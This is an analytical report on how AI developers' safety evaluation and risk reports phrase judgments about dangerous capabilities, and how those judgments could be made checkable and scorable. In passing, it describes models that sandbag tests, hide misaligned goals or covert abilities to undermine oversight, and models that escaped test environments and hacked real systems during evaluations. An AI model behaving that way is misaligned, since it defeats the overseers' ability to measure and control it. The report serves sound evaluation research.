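# Incentives to Avoid Falsifiable Judgments in AI Safety Evaluation Reports

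## What makes a judgment about AI risk checkable?

AI developers, outside testers and government institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and publish their conclusions. An evaluation report is any published document that judges a model's dangerous capabilities or risks. Executives and officials act on these reports, so it matters whether anyone could find out later that a report was wrong. But it is hard to say what evidence would show that a sentence such as "the risk is low" was wrong.

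### Who writes the reports and who acts on them

Developers usually publish a system card with each model release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from all its models, taking its safeguards into account. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under version 3 of its safety policy, a system card mainly analyses what a new model can do, while a risk report also covers models that only employees use, the security around them, and the filters and monitoring on Anthropic's products. Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months.

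Outside evaluators test models themselves or review what the developer has written. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. Governments also run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The US center is a division of the Commerce Department, but its staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

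These judgments most immediately affect whether a company releases a model. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of the model after finding that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, fell short of what a more capable model needs (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its February ratings mattered even more, because Anthropic cited the low risks it had found when it concluded that its AI development and deployment to date passed a cost-benefit test for society.

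Government officials also read AI safety evaluation reports. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argue that governments need the evidence in these reports to avoid too much caution as well as too little.

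### From a test score to a risk of harm

An evaluation report typically contains measured results, judgments that a capability is present or absent, and judgments about the risk of harm. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses finer categories, separating, for instance, claims that a safeguard is adequate from claims about the risk that remains. The three broad categories are enough to show where checking becomes difficult.

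A measured result is a statement like "the model scored 47.3% on this test, averaged over ten runs". Anyone with the same model, questions and set-up can check it by running the test again. Outsiders may not have access to these, since the questions may be secret and the company may never release the version it tested, but it is still clear how to check the result.

Saying that a model has or lacks a capability goes beyond reporting its score. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that people present benchmark scores as direct measurements, when they are inferences that assume some theory of what being capable means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites one philosophical account on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On that account, a poor performance may only mean that the testers did not get the model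 to try properly.

A made-up results table that McCaslin and colleagues offer as an example of good reporting shows how much the test set-up matters. The same AI model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the testers keep the best of five attempts. Suppose the evaluator had set a rule-out threshold of 60%, the score below which it concludes that the dangerous capability is absent. It would have cleared the model under the first two set-ups but not the third.

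Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions that must hold before a low score supports a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluators must have thought of every route to harm. Success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still do the dangerous task another way. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which is doubtful if the model can underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps defend these assumptions for misuse by people, but they currently see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own.

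One successful demonstration shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures shows that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that reliably explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. The claim "this model cannot do X" can therefore be refuted, but only if somebody keeps trying to make the model do X. One of the central claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is even harder to check. It says that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine its oversight on purpose, but a model with that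 ability might deliberately produce reassuring test results.

A judgment about the risk of harm is even harder to check, because it depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, on who uses it, and on whether the safeguards hold. The harm may also be something nobody could observe directly, such as a rise in the probability of a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic defines sabotage by an AI model as tampering that raises the risk of future catastrophe, and a footnote gives the intended scale as an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

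Even when a harm is visible, its rarity makes judgments about its likelihood hard to check. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 1%. The optimist gives a year without the disaster a probability of 99.9% and the pessimist gives it 99%, so such a year favours the optimist by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1. After ten such years, the ratio is still only about 1.1 to 1. Acting on a judgment can also make it harder to check. If a developer holds back a model because it judges the model dangerous, the harm does not occur, and nobody learns whether the judgment was right.

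### The parts of a checkable judgment

Authors can still make risk judgments that others can check, but they have to settle six things in advance.

- The model and its safeguards. The author gives the exact version and says which protections were active, because a model without its training to refuse dangerous requests can behave quite differently.
- The event or quantity. A stranger should be able to recognise it. "An intrusion that costs the victim over $1 million" will do; "a serious incident" leaves room for argument.
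- The conditions. For a test these include the tools, the number of attempts and the effort that went into prompting. For an incident they include whether the model is on sale. If the conditions never come about, the judgment is void.
- The deadline. Without one, "it has not happened yet" is always available as a defence.
- The probability or threshold.
- Who decides the outcome, and from what records.

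The deciding body can also hold details that would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive material to an independent party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen the material. A developer can therefore keep a threshold secret from the public and still be held to it.

### Refuting a judgment and grading one

A falsifiable judgment is a statement that some specified observation would show to be wrong. "This model cannot solve any of these 50 tasks" is falsifiable because a single solved task would refute it. For a broader conclusion, the author can supply a falsification condition by stating which results would have changed the conclusion. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions are met. One is that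 the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The developer sends the list to the British and American institutes before running the tests. Recording how one will interpret the results before running a test is called pre-registration, and it makes an awkward score harder to explain away.

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast such as "a 3% chance of such an incident by December". If the incident happens, the forecast looks bad, but things with a 3% chance do sometimes happen. The forecast is a scorable judgment, meaning one that gives a probability for a defined event by a set date. Readers can grade it once they know the outcome, though grades are most informative across a series of forecasts. The forecaster admits to not knowing what will happen, but gives up the freedom to say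 in January that the figure was really 0.1% or 15%.

A rating of "low" is hard to check. One reader may take it to mean one in ten and another one in ten thousand, and no outcome would show either of them, or the author, to be wrong. Changes in the rating are almost as hard to use. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the rated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. A formula doesn't help if its inputs are words. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the August report breaks this risk into products of probabilities but rates most of the factors with words such as "low"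 and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. A published scale that gave each word a range of probabilities would solve much of this problem.

### Calibration, the Brier score and confidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 10% on a hundred occasions, about ten of the events should occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecasters were far too sure of rain. Their forecasts were still informative, because it rained after only 7% of those that put the chance below 20%.

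Calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated but not much use. Brier's paper also introduced what is now called the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the version for yes-or-no events. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and on average forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

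Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice those from the formula used today. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. This shows some skill, because it rained on three of the ten occasions and a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

The score grades likelihood, which is how probable the author thinks an event is. Confidence is how good the author thinks the evidence behind that likelihood is. Someone might give a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin and a 50% chance to a tennis player they have never heard of. The likelihoods are equal, but ten minutes of watching the player could change the tennis estimate, while watching the coin would not help. Anthropic's February rating for novel chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", gives a likelihood before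 the comma and a statement of confidence after it. The statement of confidence may help an official decide whether to wait for more tests, but it cannot replace the likelihood, because an author who writes only "we are very uncertain" has not given a likelihood to grade.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer about to release Model A writes that the risk of the model attacking outside computer systems is "very low but not negligible", a phrase Anthropic used for two of its four risk ratings in February. The following three commitments could replace that sentence.

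| Part | Probability of an incident | Rule-out threshold | Prediction about the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model A, with the safeguards in its system card | A copy of Model A without refusal training | The next model in the family, without refusal training |
| Event or quantity | Model A breaks into an outsider's system without permission and causes losses above $1 million | Share of 50 network-intrusion tasks that the model solves | Share of the same 50 tasks |
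| Conditions | Any use by customers or staff, with Model A on sale throughout | Five attempts at each task, with standard hacking tools | The same; void if there is no new model in time |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027 | Before release | 30 June 2027 |
| Probability or threshold | 2% | Below 20%, the developer concludes that the capability is absent | 80% that the score is between 30% and 45% |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator, from logs and incident notices | An outside evaluator who received the threshold before the test | The same evaluator |

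The incident forecast scores 0.0004 if nothing happens and 0.9604 if the attack takes place. The threshold has no such score because it is not a probability, but it can be refuted. If Model A scores 14%, the developer may say that the capability is absent, but must withdraw the claim if somebody later gets 25% from the same model under the same conditions. The prediction about the next model scores 0.04 or 0.64, like the forecast of 0.8 above. It is probably the most useful of the three for building a track record, because every new model provides a result. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators had no track record in forecasting capabilities, and warned that there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

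The forecast covers less than the original sentence, which was presumably about attacks of every size, including a catastrophic one. A developer could forecast million-dollar incidents very well and still be badly wrong about catastrophes. It could also choose an easy threshold, or a test that has little to do with real intrusions. But readers can now see these choices and dispute them. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A reader who knows this may well think 2% is too low, and can ask the developer how it arrived at the figure.

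## How do published reports word their conclusions about risk?

Anthropic rated four dangers in its February 2026 risk report. The table shortens its descriptions of the dangers but gives the ratings in full.

| Danger | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, and makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
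| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power, or cause catastrophic harm in pursuit of dangerous goals of their own | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to get such weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts, create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

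Anthropic rates the risk from automated research "very low", which is presumably lower than "very low but not negligible" and would make that risk negligible. Anthropic may have meant that, or different people may have drafted different sections. Just below the ratings, where Anthropic uses them to justify its work, it describes all four risks as "low" without distinguishing between them.

Anthropic puts no numbers on the ratings in this summary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for its risk reports, requires an assessment of each danger, but the version that took effect in July has no numerical definition of "low" or "very low". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the August risk report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think there was a strict definition either, and expected the overall conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

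The closest thing to a scale is two examples in the February report. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people closely reviewed their work, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible". The examples show which facts would change Anthropic's mind, but "highly plausible" could still mean 10% or 70%.

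"Very low" is also a wide category. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same wording, "very low, but not fully negligible", in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. The company repeated it in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, again rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

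### Six kinds of wording

A report can state a conclusion about risk without a degree word such as "low". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which argues at length for the February sabotage rating, does this in several ways. The table sorts examples from Anthropic and OpenAI by what would show them wrong.

| Kind of wording | Example | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
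| Undefined degree word | The sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible" (Anthropic) | Nothing, until somebody gives the words a range |
| Possibility phrase | Of deliberate interference with training: "we cannot rule them out definitively" (Anthropic) | Only a demonstration that the event is impossible |
| Precautionary classification | OpenAI slows the release of a model because it cannot rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios) | No fact about the model, though outsiders can see whether the company acts |
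| Absence of evidence | An assessment "found no evidence" of dangerous goals (Anthropic) | Evidence that the assessors had in hand and overlooked, but not a later discovery |
| Limit of scope | The sabotage rating leaves out cases where people who intend harm play a central role (Anthropic) | Nothing that happens outside the limit |
| Committed claim | Opus 4.6 could not give novices enough help to develop novel biological weapons (Anthropic) | A trial in which novices succeed with the model's help |

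These examples show which wordings developers use, but it would take a systematic audit of many reports to show how common each one is.

Saying that something is possible, or can't be ruled out, excludes almost nothing. Anthropic has protections against people who might poison its training data or otherwise sabotage training, but says it cannot rule out sabotage. That would be true whether the chance were 0.01% or 30%. In August, the company explained more fully why it gave no figure for automated research. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood, but that it thinks impacts of the size it fears are "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all research. This is probably honest uncertainty, but Anthropic could still have published the range of its staff's estimates. Readers would learn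 a lot from knowing whether those estimates ran from 1% to 5% or from 1% to 90%.

Reports of finding no evidence are harder to judge because their value depends on the quality of the search. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for dangerous goals that the model might pursue consistently across many situations. It used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring and outside testing, and found no evidence of such goals. Its report of no evidence would still be true if somebody discovered such goals later, because it only describes what the assessment found. If the assessment would catch such goals nine times out of ten, finding none divides the odds that the model has them by about ten. But finding none hardly changes the odds if the model can hide its goals from the testers.

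Anthropic therefore adds that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding" dangerous goals from such an assessment, and most of the argument depends on this claim. Researchers can partly test it by deliberately giving a model a hidden goal. Anthropic did this with a weaker model and needed intensive further training to stop it from readily confessing. The result is reassuring about models of that generation, but a more capable model might hide a goal with less help. METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

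Narrowing a claim can make it more accurate and easier to check. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic improved two passages by clarifying that they covered only risks from failures like those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks. Readers may still remember only the broader claim. A developer can also omit a risk entirely. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes the system card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 as having no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, although the card acknowledges some related concerns. Critics can challenge Anthropic's "very low" rating partly because Anthropic published one.

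### Treating a model as dangerous without concluding that it is

Under the safety framework that OpenAI adopted in 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs extra safeguards before release. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other tools, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for High, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. This precautionary classification leaves open whether the model met the test.

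Anthropic says it committed to meeting a certain standard of argument about sabotage for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its rules at the time required that standard once a model could automate enough of AI research. The company says it made the commitment so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

A good defence of this practice is that a company often needs to know only whether a probability is high enough to justify acting. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a harm of $10 billion, they are worth buying whenever the probability of that harm without them is above 0.1%, so the company doesn't have to settle whether it is 1% or 30%. Waiting for a firm conclusion could mean releasing a model without safeguards in the meantime. The classification also commits the company to safeguards that outsiders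 can look for and try to get past, which makes it easier to test than a statement that the risk is "low".

Classifying a model as High does not commit a developer to a belief about what the model can do, and later events are unlikely to show whether the classification was necessary. If no novice ever makes a weapon with the model's help, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been capable of helping. A developer that classifies every new model as High also stops telling readers which models worry it most.

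The missing probability matters more when the precaution is expensive. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Delaying a flagship product costs far more than adding a filter, so the case for delay depends much more on whether the chance of such capabilities is 1% or 30%. OpenAI could be just as cautious and also publish an estimate, such as a 20% chance that the model would meet the Critical definition in a specified trial by a set date. Readers could then grade its judgment after the trial.

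### Multiplying "low" by "somewhat low"

Anthropic's August 2026 report defined the risk from misalignment as expected catastrophic harm, meaning the amount of harm weighted by its probability, after accounting for safeguards. It divided the misalignment that arises by accident in training into three kinds. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

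For each kind, thezvi reports, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total for the three kinds is the sum of the three products. This identity is correct and helps readers see where they disagree. For example, one critic may think pervasive misalignment is more probable than Anthropic does, while another may accept that estimate but distrust the safeguards. The difficulty is in how Anthropic fills in the factors. The table uses the wording of the claims in Anthropic's August report where the report provides it.

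| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed examples | "Low" | Harm "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | Harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Expected harm "low" | Harm "likely to be mitigated" |

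If safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a harm, the share that gets through is "somewhat low". To estimate the risk from pervasive misalignment, the reader therefore has to multiply a "very low" probability by an unrated harm and a "somewhat low" share. A reader who takes the probability as 0.1% and the share as 20% gets 0.02% of the full harm. Another who takes them as 5% and 50% gets 2.5%. Both readings fit the wording, but the results differ by a factor of 125, because multiplying combines a 50-fold disagreement about the probability with a 2.5-fold disagreement about the share. The harm also needs a unit, such as deaths or an added chance of global catastrophe, before anyone can compare the result with the benefits of releasing the model.

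The words support some weaker conclusions. Multiplying a harm by a probability or a share can't increase it, because neither is ever more than 1. So if a reader accepts that a probability is "low", multiplying it by a "somewhat low" share gives a result that is at most "low". Deciding whether that result is "very low" would require numerical boundaries between the categories.

The overall risk is a sum, so it can't be smaller than any of its parts. Besides accidental misalignment, Anthropic counts misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and its eighth claim rates that risk as "low". As thezvi notes, the overall rating therefore can't be below "low", however small the other risks are. Perhaps Anthropic was using "low" loosely in that claim and would have accepted "very low". If so, the categories are too imprecise for even this simple arithmetic.

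Anthropic also combines arguments whose strength it describes only in words. It bases its conclusion that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four claims. In its headings, Anthropic calls this misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in training models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given the training that the current models received, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one. Four independent reasons that each cut the odds to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their original value, but if all four depend on one shared assumption, they may lower the odds little more than one would alone.

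Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have them. The probability of hidden misalignment and the share of harm that escapes the safeguards would then both rise. An invented example shows how this affects the result of multiplying the two.

- If the models lack covert capabilities, misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and 20% of its harm gets through. The product is 0.2%.
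- If they have covert capabilities, the chance is 10% and 90% gets through. The product is 9%.
- Anthropic is 90% sure that they lack them.

The correct average is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 9%, or about 1.1%. An author who averaged each factor first would multiply a 1.9% chance of misalignment by a 27% share getting through, and get only about 0.5%. The 27% is too low because, if misalignment has occurred, the models are more likely to be the covert kind, and the share that gets through is about 57%. thezvi makes the same objection, arguing that pervasive misalignment nobody knows about has already escaped detection, so safeguards that rely on detection will probably do worse against it. Anthropic may have allowed for this when it wrote only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", but a reader can't tell from the phrase whether it allowed enough.

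### From "very low" to "low"

After considering these claims, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment "low" rather than "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the explanation, in which the company cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" but thought that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet during tests.

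The incidents were new evidence about how far Anthropic could trust its arguments, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it attributes the change to uncertainty and not to new evidence. Doubts of this kind should raise an estimate that starts near zero. In the invented example, suppose that Anthropic had originally been 98% sure that its models lacked covert capabilities, and the incidents reduced this to 90%. The average risk would nearly triple, from about 0.4% to 1.1%, even though Anthropic would still think that its original argument was probably right. So it is consistent to publish a higher rating while believing that the lower one is "likely" correct.

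Readers can't work out the estimate behind either of Anthropic's two published ratings, "very low" and "low". "Low" might be Anthropic's best estimate after allowing for error, or its best estimate might still be "very low", with a margin of safety added. An official who adds a further margin of safety needs to know which, to avoid counting the same doubt twice. thezvi read the same arguments and was inclined to call the risk "medium". Without a scale, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or about what the ratings mean.

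The two ratings also cover slightly different dangers. In February, Anthropic included catastrophes that models contributed to through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to what looks like a narrower danger, so the increase may be larger than the one-word change suggests.

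Anthropic handled doubt about automated research more openly, by describing the state of its evidence separately from its risk rating. It rated the risk "low" in August, up from "very low" in February, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. It also said it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement in its models.

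Anthropic's August report also retroactively raised a February rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi. This must be the rating for known types of weapons, since the one for novel weapons was already "low". An author who is willing can correct a rating even when its wording is vague.

### Where developers do commit themselves

Some conclusions in the same documents are much firmer. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical and biological weapons. It also thought the model was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. In the sabotage report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 "does not have any such dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Each of these claims could turn out to be false. A page after the last one, however, Anthropic says only that the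 chance of the model having such goals is "very low". This wording is more accurate, since Anthropic could hardly be certain, but discovering such goals in the model would disprove only the earlier claim.

Numbers appear more often in the evidence than in the conclusions. In the sabotage report, Anthropic claims that its training tasks are generally too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. It acknowledges that it knows of no precise definition of "narrow" and that the claim came from its researchers' intuition. To check the claim, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 examine every training environment (a task and its scoring rules) and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or broad attempts to change the world. The grading failed to run for a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Someone with access to the environments could repeat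 this exercise and get a different answer. But the scores are not probabilities, and Anthropic gives no rule for getting from them to its conclusion that the risk is "very low".

The clearest commitments are thresholds. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, AI would have automated AI research to a dangerous degree if either of two conditions were met. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

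In the August report, Anthropic also attached a test score to the first condition. Its CoBench test, as thezvi describes it, measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. The 85% line works much like a rule-out threshold, and readers could argue that a model scoring 70% might still replace most researchers, or that finding causes is only part of research. They can also check how much the next model narrows the gap of about 22 points between Model 2 and the line.

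A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer leaves it unchanged. The July version of the policy clarified that steady overall progress would not meet the second condition, even if that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration, which gave Anthropic a reason for the clarification, and Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, thezvi expects developers to find a way to avoid any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and wants it to be much harder to change rules when a decision is pending.

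According to its policy's change log, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations in October 2024 with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are real problems, but a developer that chooses the test and makes the argument after seeing what the model can do has more room to decide what the results mean. Pre-registration shortly before each test would limit that room and still leave the developer free to improve its tests.

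## How often do reports say what would prove them wrong?

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues recommended pre-registration, among other practices, in STREAM, their standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. That October, three researchers used STREAM to grade reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none of the companies had stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Three reports are a tiny sample, but a wider review of companies' safety policies had similar results, and the evidence of improvement since then is patchy.

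### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final version on two reports to see whether different graders would agree.

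Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets 1 point for meeting both ("satisfied"), 0.5 for meeting only the minimum ("partially satisfied") and 0 otherwise ("not satisfied"). Three criteria are most relevant to whether a reader could find out that a conclusion was wrong.

| Criterion | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out and rule-in thresholds | Whether a score on this test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer chose them before or after the test |
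| Falsification conditions | Which results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether the developer pre-registered this, in public or with a credible third party |
| Near-term predictions | How performance might improve within 3–6 months through better prompting and tools, and what that would mean for the risk | An explanation, and a tentative date by which a model in the same family might reach an important threshold |

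McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the threshold criterion with an invented test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model can't. It reasons that novices with undergraduate science training score 60%, and that the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower than novices very probably lacks expert skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would not need.

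A developer can use this threshold to clear a model, but no score on the test can show that the model is dangerous. Such a test is adequate while models are weak. Once they pass the easy tests, the developer has to name some other result that would count against the model, which is what the falsification criterion is for. In the invented example, a developer sends the British and American institutes a list of five conditions. One is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards. So a developer can pre-register a role for human judgment as well as for scores. It can also change its interpretation later if it discloses the change.

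The criteria are lenient in places. As one is worded, a developer can get full credit for stating whether it pre-registered its interpretation, so an honest "no" may be enough. Predictions can be qualitative, so "we expect moderate improvement" might get credit although nobody could check it against the results. The total score can also hide these gaps. About 23 criteria apply to a typical test, because some are alternatives to one another, and a report could fail all three in the table and still get 20 points. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can do well.

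### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June, before the STREAM standard existed, so the grades reflect how they reported without it. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them worked separately before all three agreed on the grades, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their reasoning to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalising the grades.

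Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. Those seven included falsification conditions, sample questions and full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

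Two of the companies came fairly close to giving falsification conditions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. But neither explained in its report how the results would combine, so a reader can't tell whether a model that passes the threshold on three tests out of eight would get a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, since nobody is sure how much weight each test deserves. They suggest that companies publish a non-binding, indicative set of results that would signal substantially higher risk. Such a list would still be useful, because a company that departed from it would have to explain why.

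A threshold also means little unless the developer specifies which version of the test it applies to. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 outscored o1 by 44% to 35%.

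Three reports on one kind of test for one kind of risk can't show how common falsification conditions are. If half of all reports had them, three reports picked at random would all lack them one time in eight. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies had published little or nothing about their biological tests, so probably only a very small share of developers gave such conditions in spring 2025. *Audit Cards* (2025), which also reviewed existing evaluation reports, found other common omissions. Most reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

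### High scores and reassuring conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, criticised the same companies in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies didn't explain why their test results, which often looked strong, indicated that the models were safe.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

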